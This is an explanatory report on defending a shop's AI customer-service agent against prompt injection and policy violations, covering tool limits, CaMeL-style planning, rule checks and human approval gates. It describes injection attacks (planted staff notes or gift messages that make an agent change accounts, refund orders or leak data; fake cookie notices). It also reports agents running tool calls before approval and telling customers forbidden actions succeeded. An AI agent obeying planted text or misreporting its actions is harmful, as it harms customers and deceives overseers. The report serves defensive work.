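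An attacker can keep rephrasing a message to try to get past filters that look for suspicious wording. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) therefore argues for restricting which tools a customer-service agent can invoke, because new wording doesn't change what a tool call does. Its guarantee covers attacks that need only one forbidden call, but a sequence of individually permitted calls could still cause harm.

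Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The thief can't change accounts or pay refunds himself, but the shop's agent can, so he only has to make the agent treat his text as an instruction.

Suppose the shop's only safeguards are in the prompt. A thief writes about his own order and includes a fake note from the shop's staff. The note tells the agent to change the email address on another customer's account, refund her last order to a different card and send him her order history, though she hasn't contacted the shop. The agent's credential covers every account, so the database and the payment system accept all of these calls.

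The thief could also send the victim a gift and put the text in the gift message. When she asks about the delivery, the agent reads the message while she is logged in, so restricting the agent to the logged-in account no longer protects her. The limits therefore do different things in the two attacks:

| Limit | Text in the thief's own message | Text the agent reads while helping the victim |
|---|---|---|
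| Account number comes from the login | The agent can't reach her account | No protection, because she is logged in |
| Email goes only to the address on file | No protection by itself, because the thief's address is on file | Her details can't go to the thief |
| Refund goes to the original payment method | The money returns to her card | The money returns to her card |
| Code goes to the old email address | The address stays the same | The address stays the same unless she enters the code |
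| Credential covers a single refund | The software issues none for her order | A refund of her own order can still pass |
| Caps per customer and per day | They limit the total loss | They limit the total loss |

With all six limits in place, the gift message could still trigger a refund that the victim didn't ask for, but the thief wouldn't receive the money. He would gain more by using the planted text to get an undeserved refund on his own order. The limits would allow that refund, up to the order value and the caps, just as they would if he lied to the agent about a missing parcel.

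### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further by keeping the text an agent reads away from the model that chooses its actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund if the courier has lost her parcel:

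1. A planning model sees her request and the tool descriptions, but not the courier's message. It writes a short program that fetches the message, asks whether the parcel is lost and, if so, refunds the order.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns an answer such as "lost" or "delivered".
3. The interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may see it.
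4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. It could, for example, refuse to send an email to an address that came from the courier's message.

If the courier's message contains a planted instruction to email out the customer list, the list isn't sent, because the program has no step that does this. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an example in which the plan does include sending an email, and planted text changes the recipient's address. The labels let the interpreter block that email.

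This design relies on the user's request being legitimate, so it fits a personal agent better than a shop's support agent. Anyone can be a shop's customer, including a thief. The planning model would treat the thief's message as a legitimate request, so the shop would still have to restrict the tools to the thief's own account.

### What CaMeL and its successors cost

CaMeL protects agents well in tests, but they complete fewer tasks with it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent. The remaining attacks worked because one agent put text it had fetched into its instructions to the next agent, whose planning model treated that text as trusted. A revised version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data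 separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been vulnerable to 36.1% and 24.6% of the attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, because in large tests, attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every frontier model.

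In tests on a separate set of tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step when a result showed that it needed one.

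That problem can be much worse when the agent has to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, where, for instance, a checkout page tells the agent to log in first. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL had done well, require this kind of replanning. A shop's requests probably fall between the two benchmarks, since many refunds follow a predictable path.

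*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent revise its plan freely and checks each tool call instead. A language model extracts some of the facts for the check, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and fixed rules then decide whether the call may run. The results below are for the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, with task completion measured in runs without an attack.

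| Defence | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's loss of 67 points on AgentDojo is about three times the average loss that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured. The teams tested their own adaptations of CaMeL on different tasks and models, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the loss the design causes in general.

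ActGov's results also depend on its rules, which Zhang and colleagues developed with half of each benchmark's attack cases and had people review. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 60.0% to 10.0%. A shop would therefore have to develop and test rules on its own requests, and might have to do so again whenever it adds a tool.

Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's fixed plan but check all of it before any tool runs. One of their rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. The shop could use the same method to reject a plan that changes an email address and then pays a refund. When a plan fails the check, the software describes the sequence that broke the rule so that the planning model can repair the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it uses a simplified model of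 what the program could do.

Planted text can still influence an agent that follows a fixed plan, because it can affect which branch the agent takes. If false text in the courier's message makes the reading model answer "lost" when the parcel has arrived, the shop pays a refund through a step that was already in the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They also showed that a fake cookie notice could send such an agent to an attacker's website, because the plan included a step for closing cookie notices.

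Companies have barely begun to use designs like these. None of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined let users label data by how much the agent should trust it. For most shops, the narrow tools and refund caps described earlier are a more realistic place to start, since they need only ordinary software.

### Harm within the limits

An agent can stay within every limit and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a customer has two $180 orders, one delivered and one lost, and asks for a refund on the lost one. The agent refunds the delivered order by mistake. The order is hers, the amount is correct and the money goes to the original card, so the refund passes the payment system's checks. If she complains that the lost order still hasn't been refunded, the agent may refund that one too, and the shop will have lost $180. To catch the first error, the shop would need a rule that checks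 the delivery record.

Tighter limits reduce the size of such mistakes but block more legitimate requests. A $50 cap would have stopped both of these refunds, including the one the shop owed.

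## Checking company rules before a tool call runs

The courier's record would have shown which of the two $180 orders in the last example was lost. A policy check can look up that record before the refund runs and apply the shop's rules to it.

### Allow, ask and deny

A policy check uses the tool's name, its arguments, the current state of the company's records and the company's written policy. It returns "allow", "deny" with a reason for the agent, or "ask", which sends the call for approval.

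*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines one version of this check as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". The function changes no records and calls no model, so the same call on the same records always gets the same verdict. A programmer has already turned the written policy into the function's code, so the policy isn't an input.

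The third verdict requires software that can pause the agent. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, an IBM agent system that waits for a person's confirmation before using a tool listed as sensitive. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents software in which the model only proposes actions and the application around it authorises them, with a confirmation step for some.

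Rules that apply to the same call may conflict. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lets any denial override any permission and, when no rule matches, applies a default that the company has chosen. A natural way to extend this to three verdicts is to let "deny" override "ask" and "ask" override "allow". A shop could sensibly make "ask" the default for refunds and "allow" the default for looking up an order.

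### A refund rule for the $180 order

Suppose the shop's policy says: "Refund lost parcels in full. If the courier says a parcel arrived and the customer says it didn't, a member of staff decides." The payment system already checks who owns the order and how much is left to refund, so the rule only has to deal with the reason for the refund:

```
check issue_refund(order, amount, reason):
    status = the courier's status for this order

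    if reason is "lost" and status is "lost":
        ALLOW
    if reason is "lost" and status is not "lost":
        DENY, "The courier has not reported this order lost."
    otherwise:
        ASK
```

The customer with two orders asks for a refund on the lost one. The agent picks the wrong order and proposes a $180 refund with the reason "lost". The courier's status for that order is "delivered", so the verdict is DENY. The agent reads the explanation for the denial, looks up her orders again and proposes the same refund for the other order. This time the status is "lost" and the verdict is ALLOW.

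Another customer says her $180 parcel never came, although the courier marked it as delivered. The agent gives "not received" as the reason for the refund. Neither of the first two conditions applies, so the verdict is ASK, and an approval gate holds the refund for a person to review.

The model supplies the reason for the refund, but it can't get a refund approved by giving a false one. The reason only determines which test applies, and the result depends on the courier's record. However, the rule doesn't use the conversation, so if the agent proposed a refund when the customer with the lost parcel wanted a replacement, the rule would allow it.

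### A simulated service desk

Researchers mostly test such checks on τ²-bench, a benchmark that covers airlines, retail and telecoms. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a written policy, tools that look up information and tools that change records. The POLAR gate lowered most models' retail scores on this benchmark.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, sort the tasks by what the agent should do. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks it must refuse a forbidden change, and in the other 26 it must make a permitted change correctly. Refusal is the right outcome in only 7 of the 114 retail tasks and 43 of the 114 telecoms tasks. In one type of airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight she says she booked by accident, which the policy doesn't accept as a reason. When the agent refuses, she says instead that her plans have changed.

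The agent completes a task if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the customer what the task requires. Researchers run each task several times and often report how likely it is that k attempts would all succeed. For a task that the agent completed in c of n attempts, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts scores 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 4. The scores for larger k matter to a shop because each customer gets one attempt, and an agent that handles the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next is hard to supervise.

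Leading models complete most tasks, but not consistently. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the best models without an added check completed about 83% of airline attempts and 88% of retail attempts. Those models are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, but only on the telecoms tasks. It completed 99.1% of them at least once in three attempts, but only 74.6% on all three.

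Scores from different experiments aren't comparable, because research teams use different models to play the customer and different software around the agent. GPT-5.4 completed only 38.4% of telecoms attempts in Kang and colleagues' tests, while Palumbo and colleagues skipped the telecoms tasks because the best score on the public leaderboard was already above 98%. It is more useful to compare the same agent with and without a check.

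### Rules in code

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, expresses rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. It works in four steps:

1. It records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it and gathers the relevant facts, such as a reservation's cabin class and booking date.
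3. It derives everything that follows from those facts and the rules.
4. If a denial follows, it blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation.

One airline rule allows a cancellation only if the ticket is for business class, the airline cancelled the flight, the customer booked within the last 24 hours, or she has insurance that covers her reason. Calling an accidental booking a change of plans doesn't help her, because neither description meets any of these conditions. FORGE also uses its record of earlier events to enforce rules about what has already happened, such as a retail rule that the agent must read an order's details before changing it.

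Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with and without FORGE. The agent had the written policy in its prompt in both conditions. Each cell below shows the result without FORGE, then with it.

| Agent's model | Airline: average success | Airline: all four attempts | Retail: average success | Retail: all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
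| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 72.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34.0% → 62.0% | 82.9% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 68.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% | 74.6% → 77.2% |

GPT-5.2 gained the most, especially in consistency. Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks, but FORGE blocked its calls in only 2 of the 50, so chance probably explains most of the drop.

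FORGE blocked 93 calls in the airline tests and 153 in the retail tests, spread over roughly one attempt in ten. The blocked calls included 42 cancellations of ineligible reservations, 24 retail refunds to the wrong destination and 27 retail changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. On combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked at least one call, average success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% in the airline tests and from 74.0% to 82.3% in the retail tests, while success on the other combinations hardly changed.

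The checks take almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, the median wait for a verdict was 0.72 milliseconds, in conversations that lasted about a minute.

Blocking an agent's calls helps it finish more tasks, which Reddy and colleagues explain by what they call silent violations. The airline's cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists but not that the policy allows the cancellation, so it carries out a forbidden cancellation without returning an error, and the agent tells the customer that everything is fine. In their tests of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without producing any error. A check turns the silent violation into an error message that the agent can respond to.

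Four short checks for the airline desk covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without them did so in at most one of 16.

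Nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o mini came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls, none of them in the correct solution. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, but 40 of those calls were correct. The same people wrote both checks as short pieces of code from the same policy, so a company can't assume that a check works because it looks simple.

Checks in code add little when the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks where the tools themselves reject many forbidden calls, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when similar checks were added, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the drop came from a bug that blocked calls the agent had already corrected. The shop should find out what its payment system already rejects before writing the same rules in code.

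### Questions about the conversation

No database field records whether the customer wanted a refund or a replacement. Something has to read the conversation, and *Think Before You Act* combines a model that does this with checks in code. The system, JevAct, handles each change to the records as follows:

1. Code tests the facts that the records contain, such as dates, amounts and counts.
2. A separate model called Kev answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the call, giving a probability for each answer. One of the airline questions is whether the customer actually asked for the cancellation or only enquired about it.
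3. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.
4. If the code finds a violation, or the answers break the rule that combines them, JevAct returns the call to the agent with an explanation.

The threshold lets doubtful calls through. If Kev gave a 30% probability that the customer asked for a refund, the refund would pass, although it probably shouldn't. A shop with staff available could have the check return "deny" up to 5%, "ask" between 5% and 50%, and "allow" above 50%.

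JevAct itself never returns "ask". After it has sent a call back twice, the agent's next proposal runs without a check. This prevents endless loops, but it means JevAct can prompt an agent to reconsider but can't stop one that keeps trying.

The share of airline tasks that agents completed on all three attempts rose for four models and fell for two. When GPT-4.1 was tested with one attempt per task, most of the improvement seemed to come from the code. Success was 50.0% without checks, 57.1% with Kev's questions alone, 68.0% with the code alone and 72.0% with both. When the system sent back every change once without checking it, success stayed at 50.0%. For gpt-oss-120b, sending changes back without checking them helped as much as the real checks did, so that agent may have benefited mainly from a second chance.

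ActGov, which the previous section compared with CaMeL, gives the model less control. Zhang and colleagues let the model choose only from short lists of permitted values, and code fills in any value it can compute from the system's state. The model can still choose a wrong value, but it can't add text to justify an exception.

### Checking the steps before the call

Some violations happen before the agent proposes any change. A telecoms agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and confirm the result, in that order. If it gives the customer instructions without diagnosing the fault, there may be no tool call to check.

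PolicyGuide, from Kang and colleagues, turns the whole policy into a flowchart. After each customer message, a second model uses the conversation and tool results to work out how far each request has progressed through the flowchart. It stops at the first requirement the agent hasn't met and sends the agent instructions for the next step. Software stores each request's position between turns, so neither model has to keep track of it.

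The team compared this with PolicyGuard, its earlier system, in which a model checks only the calls that change records. GPT-5.4 was the agent in both cases. The table shows the share of tasks it completed on all four attempts.

| Desk | No check | Each change checked | Whole procedure checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

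The differences in the retail row are too small to rule out chance. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' analysis of the policies, which found that requirements about the order of steps are common in the telecoms policy (54.0%) and rare in the retail one (3.6%). Most of a refund's requirements can be checked when the agent proposes it, so the shop would probably gain little from PolicyGuide. It would also pay about 40 cents per conversation for the second model.

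PolicyGuide also improved how the telecoms agent reached its results. Two of the researchers wrote a separate list of the steps each task required. The agent got the right result by an acceptable route in 56.2% of attempts with PolicyGuide, 17.5% without a check, and 13.1% when each change was checked on its own.

In IBM's CUGA, Shlomov and colleagues also try to influence the earlier steps. They insert step-by-step instructions into the prompt when a request matches a known type, and add warnings to the descriptions of particular tools. On 26 back-office tasks, an open model's success rate rose from 46.2% without these policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. Some policies steered the agent away from unreliable tools or listed questions it couldn't answer, so the gain reflects better instructions as well as better control.

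### How rules in code and rules judged by a model fail

Code works well for conditions that can be checked against a record, such as a date, an amount, a status or an identity. A mistake in the code produces the same error every time, as it did in the baggage check. This does some harm before anyone notices, but a programmer who sees two or three bad verdicts can find and fix the faulty line, which corrects all later verdicts. The check also depends on accurate records. If the courier marks a delivered parcel as lost, the shop's rule will allow the refund.

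Code is a crude way to check what was said in a conversation. FORGE's airline rules require the customer to confirm a change before it runs, but the confirmation can appear anywhere earlier in the conversation and can concern a different reservation, so a "yes" to one change could count as confirmation of another. CUGA's filter for forbidden requests checks their wording for keywords and similarity to stored examples. In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, a reworded request got past this filter and the agent wrote code to delete a database, but the check on the tool call paused the deletion.

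A model can link "go ahead with the second one" to a particular refund, but its judgment of the same conversation may vary from one run to the next, and a customer can influence it. Kang and colleagues tested this influence with simulated customers who used persuasion and false claims to seek forbidden changes from the airline. These customers succeeded in 20.0% of attempts against an agent without checks, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 8.7% against PolicyGuide. Even at 8.7%, someone who keeps trying could still expect to succeed within about a dozen attempts.

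These results favour using code to decide whatever can be checked against the records, and a model only for questions about what the customer said. The model can safely make a verdict stricter, for example by changing "allow" to "ask" when it finds no sign that the customer wanted a refund, but it shouldn't be able to overturn a denial by the code.

The company also has to choose what happens when a check crashes. The checks by Reddy and colleagues allow the call, which avoids blocking honest customers but leaves the action unprotected. PolicyGuide similarly continues without its second model if that model fails. For refunds and account changes, "ask" seems a better choice.

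### Turning a policy document into rules

Someone has to translate the company's policy into rules. Reddy and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. *Think Before You Act* used Claude Opus 4.6 to write both the questions and the code. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draw the flowcharts, then checked them against the policy. A language model makes this much faster, since each desk's policy in τ²-bench runs to hundreds of lines. But Palumbo and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees the model's translation is correct. They recommend checking that every requirement in the document has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it.

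Translating the policy into pseudocode also shows where it is vague. The shop's sentence about lost parcels doesn't define when a parcel counts as lost. The pseudocode requires the courier to declare it lost, which some couriers may never do. A clerk would use judgement after two or three weeks without news, but the rule would keep denying the refund until someone added the number of days after which a parcel counts as lost.

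Small wording mistakes can change what a rule does. In one telecoms case, the compiler wrote a rule that let the agent stop trying to switch on a customer's roaming if she wasn't travelling. That condition looked satisfied even when nobody had asked whether she was. The fix was an instruction not to treat a condition as ruled out if nobody has discussed it.

Overly strict rules are fairly easy to find because they produce refusals. In *Think Before You Act*, the software dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions, mostly because Kev marked them as violations suspiciously often. The researchers also switched off an airline check on transfers to human staff because it flagged 26% of transfers in conversations that had otherwise gone well.

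Missing rules are harder to find, because the agent's call runs and nobody gets an error. The researchers examined 101 calls that they knew to be wrong, and 42 of them passed every question. The questions covered the company's policy, while many of the errors concerned what the customer had asked for. A shop that reviews only blocked calls will miss these mistakes, so it also needs to review some of the allowed ones.

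ActGov searches for gaps in the rules before they go live. A language model drafts the rules, and the company states properties that must always hold. A solver, which is software that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then searches for a case that the rules allow but the properties forbid. For example, the shop might require staff approval for every refund on a delivered parcel. If it later added a rule allowing small goodwill refunds to long-standing customers, the solver would find that such a customer could get a refund on a delivered parcel without approval. Someone would then have to decide which rule the shop meant. If the solver finds no conflict, none exists among the situations that the fields can describe, but the solver can't check a property that nobody wrote down.

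### What checks cost in completed tasks

The main practical objection to policy checks is that they make agents less useful. Counting broken rules can't test this on its own, because an agent that refused everything would never break one. Kang and colleagues' airline results help because they separate the tasks where the agent should refuse from those where it should act. The agent is GPT-5.4, and the figures are averages over single attempts.

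| Check | Forbidden changes: correct refusals | Permitted changes: completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard (rules in code) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard (a model checks each change) | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide (a model checks the procedure) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard, from another research team, supports the objection. Its rules raised correct refusals by about 10 percentage points but halved the share of permitted changes that the agent completed. Most companies would find that a bad trade-off. PolicyGuard refused every forbidden change without measurably reducing the share of permitted changes completed, and PolicyGuide improved both measures.

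The FORGE rules and the cancellation check are also code and both raised success, so these results don't show that code is a worse basis for checks than a model. Whether the rules match the policy and whether the agent can recover from a refusal seem to matter more. In the FORGE tests, agents completed about three-quarters of the airline attempts in which FORGE had blocked a call. But in one task that Reddy and colleagues describe, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

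Rules against prompt injection interfere with ordinary tasks more than rules about refunds do. Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on AgentDojo, the injection benchmark from the previous section, with rules that trace where each argument came from. The share of successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Rules about the origin of an argument also stop honest requests that depend on outside text, whereas a refund rule blocks something the shop never wanted. A company should therefore measure separately how much each set of rules reduces task completion.

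### From a simulated desk to a live one

τ²-bench simulates a service desk with no real money at stake, and several of its features probably make checks look better than they would in a real shop. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their checks on the same 50 tasks, so the checks may fit those tasks better than they would fit others. The gain was 30 points instead of 12 when they counted only eight tasks with many of the violations they were looking for.

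JevAct's benefit also depended on which model played the customer. JevAct raised the telecoms scores of all eight models in the main experiment, where GPT-4.1 played the customer, but the gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b took that role. It could also disappear with real customers, who may get angry, send photographs or return days later.

The mix of requests may be the biggest difference. Nearly half of the airline tasks call for a refusal, but most people who contact a shop want something they are entitled to. Suppose a check stops 95% of forbidden calls and mistakenly stops 2% of harmless ones (false positives). In 1,000 requests with the benchmark's airline mix, it would block 456 forbidden calls and about 10 harmless ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 requests were forbidden, it would block 19 of those and about 20 harmless ones. With the same error rates, about half of the customers it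 turned away would have made legitimate requests.

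## How an approval gate pauses and resumes an agent

The shop's refund rule returned "ask" for a $180 parcel that the courier marked as delivered but the customer says never came. The approval gate has to hold the refund until someone decides, which could take two minutes or two days. In that time, the server may restart, the courier may find the parcel, or the customer may ask for something else.

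The gate has to be software that withholds the tool call, because a question in the chat doesn't stop the call from running. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a coding agent asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited the file in the same turn, before the user could answer. This is one person's report, but any agent could fail this way if its tool calls don't have to wait for the user's answer.

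### From the held call to the payment

With a working gate, the refund goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes `issue_refund` with the order number, $180 and the reason "not received". The shop's software runs the policy check, gets "ask" and doesn't run the refund code.
2. The software saves the proposed call together with the state of the run, which includes the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. It gives the request a reference number and an expiry time.
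3. The request goes to someone with the authority to decide, along with the facts they need.
4. The reviewer approves or rejects it. The software checks who the reviewer is and whether the request is still open.
5. If the reviewer approved it, the software reloads the state, checks the order again and sends the saved refund to the payment system once.
6. The agent receives the result and tells the customer.

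The model does nothing between steps 2 and 5, so the shop's software should tell the customer that a staff member is looking at her request.

### How OpenAI and AWS pause the work

In OpenAI's software for building agents, a run that reaches a tool marked as needing approval pauses and returns a list of the calls awaiting a decision, along with a copy of its state. The developer's application approves or rejects each call, then passes the state back to continue the same run. If the decision will take a while, the application can store the state in a database. The same method works when the tool belongs to a second agent that the first one called.

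OpenAI's code sample approves every held call as soon as it appears. This demonstrates the mechanism, but a developer who copied the sample unchanged would have a gate that never stopped a call.

One of several methods AWS describes uses Step Functions, its service for running multi-step workflows. The workflow issues a token and pauses. A separate approval application shows the request to a reviewer, then returns the token with a message that the step succeeded or failed. The application holds the credentials for returning the token, so the reviewer never contacts Step Functions directly.

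Amazon Bedrock Agents, another AWS service, works more like OpenAI's software. It can return the function's name and arguments to the application, which asks the user to approve or reject the call. A setting called return of control hands the whole call to the application, which can then also validate it or change its arguments.

The main difference for a developer is how much they have to build. With OpenAI's software, the application has to store the state, find a reviewer and decide when to stop waiting. Step Functions stores the paused workflow and has built-in time limits that can send an unanswered request to someone else. Bedrock Agents leaves time limits to the application. AWS considers Bedrock's methods better when the application's user is also the approver, and Step Functions better when the reviewers are separate. The shop may need both, because customers confirm some actions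 and staff decide others.

A program shouldn't have to stay running during a long wait for approval. AWS warns that on AgentCore, its hosting service for agents, code that blocks while waiting for a reviewer can stop responding to health checks, and the service then ends the session after 15 minutes. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a workflow that can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

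The Agentic AI Foundation describes a design in which the server ends the web request and gives the client a value to send back once a person has answered. Any of the company's servers can then continue the work. A demonstration of the design signs this value so the server can detect changes. Without a signature, a customer might be able to edit a refund amount stored in the value.

### Approving one exact refund

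After an employee approves the $180 refund, the gate should run the call it saved in step 2. If the software asked the model to propose the call again, the model might propose $1,800 or choose the wrong order. The approval should cover every argument, the customer's account and the destination of the money. If the call passes through other systems on the way, the software can compute a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes when any argument changes, and compare fingerprints before paying.

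Widely used software hasn't always strictly tied approvals to the stored calls. Microsoft included a fix for this in the 13 November Python release of its software for building agents, according to the release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

The reviewer's screen has to show the saved call too. If it shows a summary written by the model instead, the summary could describe a $180 refund as $18, and the employee would approve something different from what runs. Cloudflare advises developers to show all the arguments. But an argument may only refer to content stored elsewhere. An email call might contain only a template number, and a colleague could edit the template while the request waits, so the gate should save and display the finished email.

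A reviewer may want to change the call, for instance to refund $120 instead of the $180 the customer asked for, because she received part of the order. The changed call is a new one, so it has to pass the policy check again. The customer may also need to confirm the lower amount.

### Checking the order again

An approval can be out of date by the time the software acts on it. Suppose the shop holds the $180 refund on Monday, a colleague refunds $100 of the same order by phone that evening, and the reviewer approves the original refund on Tuesday. Only $80 remains refundable, so the payment system rejects the request. The software shouldn't reduce the refund to $80 by itself, because nobody approved that amount.

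The payment system won't detect other changes. The courier may have found and delivered the parcel, or the shop may have sent a replacement. The customer may have written again to say she would prefer a replacement to a refund. OpenAI's software resumes from a state saved before that message, so the application has to check for newer messages and cancel the held refund if she no longer wants it.

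Running the policy check again catches some of these changes, but it could also send the refund back to the queue forever, because the courier's status is still "delivered" and the rule returns "ask" each time. An approval should satisfy the "ask" that prompted it, as long as the facts the reviewer relied on haven't changed, but a new "deny" should still stop the payment.

### Paying once

The shop could pay twice if two employees click "approve" at the same moment, or if a network fault delivers one approval twice. It can prevent a double payment in either case by letting only one process change the request's status from "approved" to "paying". A crash is harder to handle, because if the server sends the refund and fails before it records the result, it will have no record of whether the customer got her money when it restarts.

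The unique reference that exposes repeated refunds, or key, solves this too, but the software has to create it when it first holds the refund and save it with the call. If it created a new key for each attempt, the payment system would treat the second attempt as a new refund. The whole resume step then looks like this:

```
resume(request):
    if nobody approved it, or the approval has expired:
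        STOP
    if the facts the reviewer relied on have changed:
        ASK again
    if the policy check now returns DENY:
        STOP
    change the status from "approved" to "paying"
        (STOP if another process already has)
    send the saved refund with the saved key
    record the result
```

After a crash, the request's status is still "paying". The software then sends the same refund with the same key, and the payment system returns the first result instead of paying again.

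Resuming can also repeat work from before the pause. When an agent writes a program that calls tools, Cloudflare's system restarts that program from the beginning after an approval. It takes the results of completed calls from a log and runs only the approved call and whatever follows it. Without the log, a program that had emailed the customer before pausing for approval of a refund would send the email again.

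*Human-in-the-loop approvals*, an online guide for developers who use Microsoft's agent software, describes a hosted agent that repeated a tool call without asking for approval again. A person had approved the call once, and it ran correctly. A later, unrelated message in the same conversation made the agent run the tool again, with no visible sign. The trigger was a link from the new message back to the response that had handled the approval. The guide traces the fault to Microsoft's hosting layer, because it also occurred in direct calls to the agent that bypassed the user interface.

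According to the guide, which is a developer's account rather than Microsoft's own, the bug is number 6851 on Microsoft's public issue tracker and was still open in July 2026. The notes for Microsoft's Python release of 13 November list several fixes to approvals but don't mention this issue, so it's unclear from them whether Microsoft has fixed it. The guide's workaround is to leave out the link after an approval, which loses a little of the agent's memory of the conversation.

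The key would protect the shop from this bug too, if the refund tool always used the key saved with the approval. The limit on refunds helps less because repeated small refunds can stay within it, and emails have no such limit.

The guide recommends testing that an approved call runs once, that a rejected call never runs, and that later messages don't trigger either call. The tester should check the records rather than the chat. The guide describes another fault, in which the approval card works and the agent replies normally, but the decision never reaches the remote agent that runs the tool. The shop's customer could then read that her refund is on its way when nobody has sent it.

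### Rejection and expiry

After a rejection, the refund code must not run, and the agent must receive the reason, or the model may propose the same call again. In November 2026 Microsoft changed its code samples so that a rejection includes an explicit reason not to retry, according to Releasebot. The model could still fail to follow that instruction, so the shop should also record the rejection against the order. A different employee who receives a new request for $179 can then see the earlier rejection.

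The reviewer's reason may not be suitable to share with the customer. An employee might write "third missing parcel this year, possible fraud", and a model that receives this note could repeat it in the chat. The approval screen should therefore have one field for the internal reason and another for what the agent may tell the customer.

Requests also need a time limit, or they can wait indefinitely when a reviewer is away. Cloudflare's examples include a reminder after four hours, escalation to a manager after 24 hours and a limit of seven days. AWS recommends trying another reviewer and then falling back to a safe action, usually blocking the call. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises blocking the action if review times out.

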